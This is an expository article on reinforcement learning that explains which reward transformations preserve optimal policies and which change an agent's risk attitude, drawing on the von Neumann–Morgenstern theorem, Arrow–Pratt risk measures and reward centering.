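# Which Reward Transformations Leave Optimal Policies Unchanged and Which Alter Risk Attitude

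## Rewards, returns and the places where a transformation can act

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. A designer chooses the numbers, and could give a chess program 1 for a win or 100. Some changes to the rewards, such as doubling all of them, do not affect which behaviour is best. Other changes preserve the ranking of outcomes but can make an agent refuse a gamble it would otherwise have accepted. This happens because a standard agent judges a gamble by its average reward, which depends on the gaps between the numbers as well as their order. Rewards therefore form a cardinal scale, where the size of each gap matters, rather than an ordinal scale, where only the order does.

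### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

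The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Many tasks break into episodes, such as single plays of a game. The episode outcome is the return from one episode, before averaging over chance. When γ = 1, it is the sum of the episode's rewards.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, and its action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write J(π) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over starting states, and call a policy optimal if it maximises J. Sutton and Barto use a slightly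 stricter definition, which requires the highest value in every state, and every finite process has at least one such policy. An agent that ranks policies by J is an expected-return maximiser.

An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates these quantities. The agent stands at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back to the fork, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. The loop repeats forever and is deterministic. Always going left has the value 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right has the value 2γ/(1 − γ²), so right is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the two values are about 5.26 and 9.47. Going left once and then always right has the value 1 + 0.81 × 9.47, or about 8.67, so left has an advantage of about −0.8 under the optimal policy. At γ = 0.5 the two directions tie. Both policies are then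 optimal, as is any mixture of them, which is why we refer to a set of optimal policies.

Some changes to the rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged when everything else stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they induce the same optimal policies, and notes that this can hold whatever the transition probabilities are. It does hold for multiplication by a positive constant and for potential-based shaping, which adds to each reward a term built from numbers attached to the states. The discount factor γ has to stay fixed, since changing it alone moves the optimum at the fork from left to right. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) even classes γ with the designer's preferences, because it does not originate in the environment.

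### A sure outcome and two gambles

The fork involves no chance, but most of the difficulty with reward transformations comes from chance. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, receives one reward, and the episode ends. The return then equals that reward, and discounting has no effect. The agent can take a sure 4 or gamble A, which gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. Gamble B, which gives 7 or 0 with equal probability, adds a fourth outcome. Each option is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes.

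| Option | Possible outcomes | Mean | Advantage under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10 or 0, even odds | 5 | 0 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Gamble B | 7 or 0, even odds | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The expected-return maximiser ranks A first, the sure 4 second and B last, and its only optimal policy is to take A every time. It values each lottery at exactly its mean, which makes it risk-neutral on this scale. The two gambles sit on either side of the sure 4 so that a departure from neutrality can show in either direction. An agent that prefers the sure 4 to A must value A at less than its mean of 5, and is risk-averse. If it instead prefers B to the sure 4, it values B at more than its mean of 3.5, and is risk-seeking. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's choices among lotteries amount to maximising an average of some numerical scale.)

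A and B have the same odds and the same losing outcome, but A has the better prize, so anyone who prefers higher outcomes prefers A to B. The order of the outcomes is enough to settle that comparison, but not to rank the sure 4 against A and B. That ranking depends on how the gap from 0 to 4 compares with the gap from 4 to the prize.

### Four places for the same function

Let f be a monotone transformation, that is, a strictly increasing function of a number. A designer can apply it to each step's reward, to the whole return of an episode, to the expected return after averaging, or to the learning signal from which the agent updates its policy. The objectives for the first three of these are

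- E[f(R₁) + γf(R₂) + γ²f(R₃) + …] for each step's reward,
- E[f(G)] for the whole return,
- f(E[G]) for the expected return,

where E stands for the average over chance. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, compare all three in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the reward is a list of numbers and a utility function has to turn the list into one. Vamplew and colleagues carry the last two over to an ordinary single reward. Multiplication by a positive constant passes through sums and averages alike, so for that function the place makes no difference. For a nonlinear function the three objectives can have different optimal policies.

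Applying a strictly increasing function f after averaging preserves the ranking of policies, including ties, because f(J(π₁)) > f(J(π₂)) exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂). In the example, f maps the means 5, 4 and 3.5 to three numbers in the same order.

The agent applies f to the outcomes 0, 4, 7 and 10 before averaging. Monotonicity guarantees that f(4) lies between f(0) and f(10), but a nonlinear f can put it on either side of their midpoint, which is the value of gamble A. A function that never reorders two outcomes can therefore reorder two policies and change the agent's risk attitude. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly describes the objective E[f(G)] as naturally risk-aware.

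*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an early example of the reversal, with two objectives and a utility function that multiplies their returns. Apart from a common factor due to discounting, one policy averages 1.5 on each objective and the other averages 1. Multiplying the averages gives the first policy a utility of 2.25 and the second a utility of 1. Multiplying the returns in each episode before averaging gives 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second, because the first policy always gets zero on one of the objectives. The first policy has the higher average on both objectives, and the product rises with each objective when both are positive, so the reversal comes entirely from the order of averaging and multiplying.

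The appropriate order depends on who bears the result. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day, and cares about average power use and delay, with a patient who will go through a treatment once. The average over many patients matters little to that patient, so the patient's utility function should be applied to the individual outcome.

A function of each step's reward acts even earlier, before the agent adds up the rewards. In the one-step example this is the same as acting on the return. In longer episodes the two can lead to different policies, with or without chance. In the main illustration in Mertens and colleagues, three workers of differing skill share three toxic tasks over a 30-day month. The utility functions are smooth increasing steps, centred on a dose of 25 a day or 400 a month. With the daily function applied at each step, the learned policy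 mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill. By the stated skill and toxicity figures, the most skilled worker on the most toxic task then takes about 17.5 units a day, well below the daily centre, but about 525 over the month, well above the monthly one. With the monthly function applied to each month's total, the policy rotated the workers and held all three near 400. With the same function applied to the average total instead, the policy protected the two more skilled workers and let the third take the excess.

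The mathematical point does not depend on the experiment, which Mertens and colleagues acknowledge is a proof of concept. The experiment used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each objective, so some of the difference between the policies could come from the algorithms.

Transforming the whole return also makes computation harder. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward now and the discounted value of what follows. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a nonlinear function of the return breaks this additivity. The best next action can then depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the algorithm may need to include the rewards received so far in the state.

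The learning signal is the least visible of the four places where a transformation can act. Agents rarely know J, so they estimate values or advantages from samples and use those estimates to adjust the policy. Applying a strictly increasing function to finished action values just before the agent picks the highest doesn't change its choice, because those values are already averages. But if the algorithm feeds the transformed values back into its estimates for earlier states, it then averages transformed numbers, and the optimal policy may change.

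Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyze a case from language model training. The model answers each question several times, a checker marks every answer right or wrong, and the update makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to a weight. Davis and Recht show that the choice of weights, which engineers usually justify as a way to reduce noise, also determines the objective. If every correct answer gets weight 1 and every wrong one 0, training increases the average probability of a correct answer. Rejection sampling instead averages the update over the correct answers alone. A single success in eight attempts then counts eight times as much as under the 0-or-1 weights, while eight successes in eight count the same as before. The resulting objective is close to the average logarithm of the probability of a correct answer.

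The logarithm here is applied after averaging over the model's answers to a question but before averaging over questions. An increasing function is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of models only if it is applied after all the averaging. With a single question in the training set, every increasing function therefore gives an identical problem, but with several questions, the choice of function can change which model ranks higher. For example, if two questions are equally frequent, one model might answer each correctly half the time, while another has success rates of 90% and 20%. The second model has the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.5), but the first has the higher average logarithm (about −0.69 against −0.86).

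### Optimal policies, all policies, single episodes

Whether a transformation is harmless also depends on what it must preserve. The weakest requirement in common use is that the set of optimal policies stay the same. In the example, a transformation meets this requirement as long as gamble A still ranks first, even if B moves above the sure 4.

A stronger requirement is that the ranking of all policies stay the same. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, motivate this with a small grid world that contains a goal and a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the others. Walking straight into the fire and idling at the start are both suboptimal, yet most people would rather a suboptimal agent idled. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order because practical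 algorithms often have no guarantee of finding a global optimum. The language-model objectives of Davis and Recht show that the optimum can stay the same while the ranking of other policies changes. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty is optimal under every increasing function, but the ranking of imperfect models can flip, as with the two above.

One may also want to preserve the ranking of individual episodes. This neither implies nor follows from preserving the ranking of policies. If a fair coin flip gives a reward of 3 for heads and 1 for tails, swapping the two rewards leaves the mean at 2, so every policy keeps its expected return, but the heads episode is now worse than the tails episode. Conversely, a strictly increasing function of the return preserves the ranking of episodes but may change the ranking of policies, as the sure 4 and gamble A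 show.

The ranking of episodes matters because people often supply it. In a common way of learning rewards from human judgement, an assessor compares two finished episodes and says which went better. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data about a reward function contain enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. They name error-free comparisons between episodes as an exception, because order alone is insufficient when the environment is random. Even if an assessor repeatedly reported that 10 beats 7, 7 beats 4 and 4 beats 0, the agent would still not know whether to take the sure 4 or gamble A.

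## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says about reward scales

An assessor who ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes reveals the gaps between outcomes. If the assessor finds a sure 4 exactly as good as a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, then 4 lies two fifths of the way from 0 to 10 on the assessor's scale. The assessor would therefore take gamble A over the sure 4, because gamble A has the same prizes as the first gamble and better odds.

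In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when preferences between gambles can be represented by expected values on a single numerical scale. The theorem also shows that only the zero and the unit of that scale can be chosen freely.

### The four axioms

Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. Let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms for lotteries over an agent's possible histories, but the same conditions make sense for any kind of outcome:

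- Completeness: for any L and M, the agent finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both, in which case it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
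- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them. It can like an apple and a banana equally, but it can't regard justice and mercy as incomparable. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it in return for an improvement elsewhere.

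Independence is less obvious, and Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins of equal bias that both pay chocolate on tails. On heads, one coin pays an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the coin that pays the apple, whatever the bias, because the choice of coin only matters if heads comes up.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. This u is the agent's utility function. It is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that another function represents the same preferences exactly when it equals a + bu for some constants a and b > 0.

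### Building utility from indifference probabilities

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's points of indifference. With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity allow us to rank them from worst to best. (If the agent is indifferent among all of them, a constant utility will do.) By continuity, each outcome x has a probability p(x) at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p(x) and the worst otherwise. Vartiainen, in *Decisions and Market*, proves that there is only one such probability for each outcome. Raising the chance of the best outcome always improves the gamble, so the agent can't be indifferent at two different probabilities.

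Now let u(x) = p(x). By independence, we can replace each prize in a lottery with the gamble that the agent finds equally good, without making the lottery better or worse. The only prizes left are then the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome is the average of p(x) over the original prizes. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by their average utility.

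For an expected-return maximiser facing the outcomes 0, 4, 7 and 10, the indifference probabilities are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Gamble A is as good as a 0.5 chance of 10, the sure 4 as good as a 0.4 chance, and gamble B as good as a 0.35 chance. The order is the same as before, with A first and B last.

### Why only the zero and the unit are free

A positive affine transformation never changes a choice, because the average of a + bu is a plus b times the average of u. For the other direction, Bowling and colleagues take two functions u and v that rank all lotteries alike. Suppose the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability c and the worst otherwise. Both functions must then agree with this indifference:

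u(x) = u(worst) + c[u(best) − u(worst)]

v(x) = v(worst) + c[v(best) − v(worst)]

The probability c is the same in both lines because the agent's preferences determine it. Solving the first line for c and substituting it into the second gives v(x) = a + bu(x), where b = [v(best) − v(worst)]/[u(best) − u(worst)], which is positive. Two utility functions for the same agent therefore differ only in their zero point and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

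An agent that chooses only among sure outcomes needs only an ordinal utility function. Applying any strictly increasing function to the utilities leaves its choices unchanged, so utilities of 0, 4 and 10 could be replaced by 1, 2 and 3.

In reinforcement learning, the return serves as utility. Skalse and colleagues accordingly note that only positive affine transformations of the return preserve preferences over lotteries of whole episodes. They also find that an assessor's mistakes can provide information about the differences in return between episodes, without any questions about gambles. In their model, the odds that an assessor picks the better of two episodes grow exponentially with the difference in return. Such an assessor picks a return of 10 over one of 4 more reliably than a return of 4 over one of 0, and the log odds of the two choices are in the ratio 6 to 4. The result depends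 heavily on this exact pattern of errors, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error don't provide the same information.

### Three outcomes reveal a curve, two cannot

The uniqueness result implies that a nonlinear transformation of the return must change some choice. A direct proof with three outcomes shows which choices change. Let x₁ < x₂ < x₃ be three possible returns. An expected-return maximiser is indifferent between a sure x₂ and a gamble on x₃ against x₁ when the win probability p satisfies px₃ + (1 − p)x₁ = x₂, which gives

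p = (x₂ − x₁)/(x₃ − x₁).

If a strictly increasing function f transforms the returns first, the agent is instead indifferent at

q = [f(x₂) − f(x₁)]/[f(x₃) − f(x₁)].

Suppose that p and q are equal. Then f(x₂) lies the same fraction of the way from f(x₁) to f(x₃) as x₂ does from x₁ to x₃, so the three points lie on a straight line on a graph of f. If this holds for every triple of possible returns, all the points lie on one line. The line slopes upwards because f is increasing, so f is a positive affine transformation. Any other monotone transformation therefore changes the indifference probability for at least one triple, and it reverses the agent's choice at every win probability strictly between the old and new values.

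An agent that maximizes expected return is indifferent between a certain return of 4 and a gamble that returns 10 or 0 when the probability of winning 10 is 0.40. Taking square roots of the returns raises this probability to 2/√10, or about 0.63, while squaring them lowers it to 16/100, or 0.16. The agent with square-root returns therefore refuses gambles with win probabilities between 0.40 and 0.63 that the original agent would take, and the agent with squared returns takes gambles between 0.16 and 0.40 that the original agent would refuse.

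If only two returns are possible, every increasing function agrees with some positive affine transformation on them, because any two points lie on a straight line. The agent therefore maximises the probability of the better return, whatever the two values are. This exception matters for language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It doesn't conflict with Davis and Recht's result, because the logarithm in their analysis is applied to the probability of a correct answer, which can take many values.

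### Risk attitude in the running example

The table shows the two transformations applied to the earlier options. A certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that the agent values as much as a lottery. To find it, we average the transformed returns and then undo the transformation.

| Option | Mean return | Mean square root | Mean square | Certainty equivalent, square root | Certainty equivalent, squaring |
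|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 5 | 1.58 | 50 | 2.5 | 7.07 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble B | 3.5 | 1.32 | 24.5 | 1.75 | 4.95 |

Taking the square root of the rewards makes the sure 4 the only optimal choice, in place of gamble A. The agent now values A at 2.5, half its mean, so it is risk-averse. If the rewards are squared instead, the agent values A at 7.07 and is risk-seeking. A is still the best option, so the optimal policy does not change, but gamble B now ranks above the sure 4. Squaring would therefore change the optimal policy if A were unavailable.

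A nonlinear transformation can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment. The three-outcome proof shows that the transformation reverses the agent's preference between some gamble and a sure outcome, but the agent may never face that gamble, or the reversal may not change which option is best.

The direction of the shift depends on which way the function curves. A concave function, such as the square root, rises ever more slowly, so it shrinks the gaps between high outcomes relative to those between low ones. A convex function, such as the square of a non-negative number, does the reverse. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, studied how to measure risk aversion for utility functions of money. The resulting measure, which also bears the name of the economist Kenneth Arrow, is

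−u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope cancels the arbitrary unit, so positive affine transformations leave the measure unchanged. It is 0 for the raw return, 1/(2x) for the square root and −1/x for the square.

Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, sets out the main result for two increasing, twice-differentiable utility functions u and v. The following statements are equivalent:

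- u is a concave transformation of v.
- The measure −u″/u′ is at least as large as −v″/v′ at every outcome.
- The certainty equivalent under u is no higher than under v for every lottery.

A concave transformation therefore makes an agent at least as risk-averse as it was before, and a convex one makes it at least as risk-seeking. For example, if someone has already squared the returns, taking the square root only restores risk neutrality.

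For small gambles, the measure also gives an estimate of the size of the effect. The risk premium, which is a lottery's mean minus its certainty equivalent, is approximately half the variance times −u″/u′ at the mean. A lottery with even odds of 3 or 5 has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. For the square root, the formula gives a premium of 0.0625, and the exact value is about 0.0635. For gamble A, it gives 1.25, half the actual 2.5. The approximation fails for large gambles, but the ordering of certainty equivalents in Crawford's theorem still holds.

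An S-shaped function, which is convex at first and then concave, can make an agent risk-seeking among low returns and risk-averse among high ones.

A designer can also produce the same risk attitude without altering the return. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, compare maximising E[f(G)] with maximising the certainty equivalent f⁻¹(E[f(G)]), where f⁻¹ undoes f. Both objectives rank policies identically, because f⁻¹ is increasing and acts after the averaging. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether its designer applied f to the return or changed how the agent handles uncertainty.

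### From whole outcomes to step-by-step rewards

The theorem assigns utility to whole outcomes, but a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards one step at a time and adds them up with a discount. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a version of this additive form from preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis adds three axioms to the original four:

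- If two policies produce identical processes from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- The agent ranks plans for the future in the same way just before it takes an action and just after, while the next state is still unknown. Pitis calls this dynamic consistency.
- As the agent follows one policy for longer before switching to another, the utility approaches that of never switching.

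The derivation relies on the uniqueness of utility. Fix a state s and an action a, and let π be a plan for what comes afterwards. One way to score π is by U(s, a, π), the utility of taking a and then following π. Another is by E[U(s′, π)], the average utility of following π from the next state s′. By dynamic consistency both scores rank all plans alike, including plans that randomise. One score must then be a positive affine transformation of the other:

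U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, π)].

The added constant R is the reward, and the positive multiplier Γ is the discount factor. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation, except that the discount can vary with the state and action. The discount can exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as future rewards are discounted in the long run.

Pitis uses a cliff walk to show that a constant discount can be too restrictive. The agent walks forever along a low path (utility 100), a middle path (0) or a high path (50). It can jump down but never climb up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. Rewards that fit the optimal behaviour at γ = 0.9 give two of the three paths values of −30 and −20, which reverses their order. This happens for every constant γ below 1. A constant discount can still reproduce the optimal policy and its utility, so the error affects only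 the ranking of suboptimal policies.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar approach to examine Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The four axioms almost suffice for this. One could define the reward for each step as the increase in utility from adding that step to the history, but computing this reward could require remembering the entire history. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to be computed from the latest observation and action alone.

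Let t be a single observation and action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed at the start of every history. Under the fifth axiom, the agent's preference for t·A over t·B is γ(t) times as strong as its preference for A over B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues express this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries (writing γ for γ(t)):

[1/(1 + γ)](t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)]B and [1/(1 + γ)](t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)]A.

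When γ = 1, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B, and the agent doesn't mind which of the two t would delay. To recover the usual form of reward, let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The indifference then becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the reward now plus the discounted utility of what follows. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward and discount of this kind represent them.

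This reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. It cannot also be shifted by a constant, because the empty history fixes the zero of the scale. Adding a constant to every episode's return therefore differs from adding a constant to every step's reward.

The fifth axiom also helps explain why, as Abel and colleagues proved, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, the agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state, so whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on the agent's choice in the other. Bowling and colleagues show that this violates the fifth axiom, because under that axiom, placing the same transition in front of two histories can't reverse the preference between them.

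### Is independence compulsory?

Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to treating the reward hypothesis as beyond question, because a reward function can encode only goals that are comparable and measurable on a common scale. This objection mainly challenges the completeness axiom. Most of the debate about expected utility has concerned the independence axiom, which people often violate.

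The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. In the first choice, one option pays 1 million for sure. The other pays 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second choice, one option pays 1 million with probability 0.11, and the other pays 5 million with probability 0.10. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

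No utility function can represent this pair of choices. The first implies that 0.11u(1) exceeds 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), with amounts in millions, and the second implies the reverse. Within each choice, both options share a 0.89 chance of the same outcome, which is 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, and by independence the shared outcome shouldn't affect which option is preferred.

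Rank-dependent theories accommodate such choices by letting the weight an agent gives an outcome depend on the outcome's rank as well as its probability. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* summarises estimates that people tend to overweight probabilities below about one third and underweight those above it. Weighting can produce risk aversion even when utility is linear. If an agent gives the even chance in gamble A a weight below 0.4, it values A at less than 4 and prefers the sure 4. The curvature of the reward scale alone does not determine such an agent's risk attitude.

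Giving up independence can also have strange results. An agent that maximises the mean return minus three times its variance prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. But a 10% chance of 1, and otherwise 0, has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, which gives a score of −0.17, so the agent prefers a sure 0 to a gamble that might return 1 and never returns less than 0. This counts against penalising variance, but not against every alternative to expected utility, since rank-dependent theories can avoid this kind of choice.

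The dispute concerns what people do and what rational agents ought to do. It doesn't affect an expected-return maximiser, which satisfies independence by construction. If L has a higher mean than M, then pL + (1 − p)N has a higher mean than pM + (1 − p)N, because N contributes the same amount to both. The same reasoning applies after any transformation of the return, since the agent still maximises an average. A nonlinear transformation can make the agent more cautious or more daring, but it cannot produce the choices in Allais's example, which require an objective other than the average of a transformed return.

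## Multiplying rewards and adding constants

A positive affine transformation of the return never changes the choices of an expected-return maximiser. But designers usually edit the reward at each step, not the return. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the return by that number. Adding a number to every reward adds a constant to the return only if all episodes have the same length.

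### Positive, zero and negative factors

Suppose we multiply every reward by k. The return becomes

kR₁ + γkR₂ + γ²kR₃ + … = kG,

because k comes out of the sum. It also comes out of the average over chance, so the expected return of every policy changes from J(π) to kJ(π). If k is positive, kJ(π) rises with J(π), so the ranking of policies stays the same, including ties, and so does the ranking of episodes. The proof assumes nothing about the environment, so it holds for any transition probabilities, any fixed discount factor and episodes of any length.

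If k is zero, every policy earns zero reward, so all are optimal. A negative k reverses the ranking. With k = −1, the means of gamble A, the sure 4 and gamble B become −5, −4 and −3.5, so the agent now takes B. It is still risk-neutral, but it pursues the outcomes the designer wanted it to avoid.

The numerical distance between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to how differently agents will behave. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function R and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank policies in the same order. For a tiny positive ε, εR and −εR are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders, unless R makes all policies equal.

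The scale can still affect training. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) notes that multiplying the rewards by k leaves the policy learned by deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions, unchanged if the designer also divides the learning rate by k. If the learning rate stays the same, the updates grow or shrink with the rewards, and training may become unstable or slow.

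### A constant on every step

Now add c to the reward of every step. In an episode of T steps, the return changes by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or by cT without discounting. If every episode has the same T, every return shifts by the same amount, which is harmless. In a task that never ends, the shift is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, which is harmless too. But if the agent can influence when an episode ends, the shift depends on its behaviour. A positive constant rewards long episodes, and a negative one punishes them.

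For example, an agent might choose between an exit that takes one step and returns 1, and a route that takes five steps and returns 3. Without discounting, the returns change as follows:

| Constant added per step | One-step exit | Five-step route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 |

Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step makes the exit optimal. This preserves the order of the individual rewards and the gaps between them, but changes the order of the returns. The two options tie when the constant is −0.5, so subtracting less than 0.5 per step would leave the optimal choice unchanged.

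When episode length is random, adding c to every reward changes the undiscounted value of a policy to J(π) + cE[T], where E[T] is the policy's expected episode length. A negative c therefore penalizes longer episodes, which can look like a change in risk attitude. Suppose gamble A takes three steps to resolve and the sure 4 takes one. Subtracting 1 per step gives them values of 2 and 3, so the agent now turns down the gamble, but only because it takes longer. The agent would still choose a gamble with a mean of 5 that resolved in one step.

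*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general condition: a constant is harmless if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. It illustrates the failure with a grid world in which the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the designer changes the −1 to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. (With discounting, a per-step constant amounts to potential-based shaping with the final payment left out.)

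A reward function learned from human comparisons can contain an arbitrary constant of this kind. In the model of assessors' mistakes described earlier, the choice between two segments of behaviour depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If both segments have n steps, adding c to every reward raises both totals by cn, so their difference stays the same. Every value of c therefore fits the data equally well, however many comparisons the assessor makes. Skalse and colleagues showed that noisy comparisons of segments can determine the reward function, but their result relies on a richer set of comparisons, including some between segments of different lengths.

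One remedy is to give every episode a fixed length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another, which is to have each episode continue forever after it ends, in a state where the reward is always 0. This fixes the reward after finishing at 0, so a constant added only to the steps before the end would no longer cancel when a segment that finishes early is compared with one that doesn't.

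A related problem arises in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. Some algorithms learn rewards that are always positive, which biases the agent towards prolonging the episode, or always negative, which biases it towards ending the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks, tests for this bias with a three-state environment. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode early. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias does well in one and badly in the other.

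*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the bias in a method that rewards an agent for behaviour a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrations. With positive rewards, the agent failed in every environment tested, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards that could take either sign. The reward functions differed by more than a constant, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding one, but episode lengths changed in the direction expected from the cT term.

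### Subtracting the average reward

Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task does not change the optimal policy, and *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes use of this. Its method keeps a running estimate of the average reward per step and subtracts that estimate from each reward before the agent learns from it.

Their three-state example shows why centering helps. The agent moves around a loop that gives a reward of 3 on one transition and 0 on the other two, so the average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Choosing actions well depends on the differences between these values, which are about 2 at most, but a standard algorithm must first learn that every state has a value of about 100. Errors in learning this shared amount can hide the differences. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

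Centering preserves the advantage of better policies, even though their average reward is higher, because the agent subtracts the same current estimate whichever action it takes. For Q-learning with a separate stored value for each state and action, Naik and colleagues prove that a version of centering converges to action values that differ from the usual optimal ones by a single constant, so the best action in each state is the same. The proof requires suitably decreasing step sizes and a fixed way of gathering data under which the agent can get from any state to any other.

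In one experiment, the agent accepted or rejected jobs arriving in a queue, and the researchers added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Standard Q-learning learned at substantially different speeds in the five versions, although they all had the same best policy. With centering, the learning curves were similar. In later tests on simulated robots, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering improved the average reward per step, with mean gains from about 9% to 158% across groups of results.

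A constant also affects exploration. Suppose all value estimates start at 0 in an endless task with γ = 0.9. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the true values by 10, which has the same effect as keeping the rewards and starting every estimate 10 higher. Tried actions then look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores more. Adding a positive constant has the opposite effect, and *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* uses it to make agents more conservative.

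Centering is unsafe when episodes can end. In the grid world that pays −1 per step, the average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0. Naik and colleagues observe that all policies are then equally good and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

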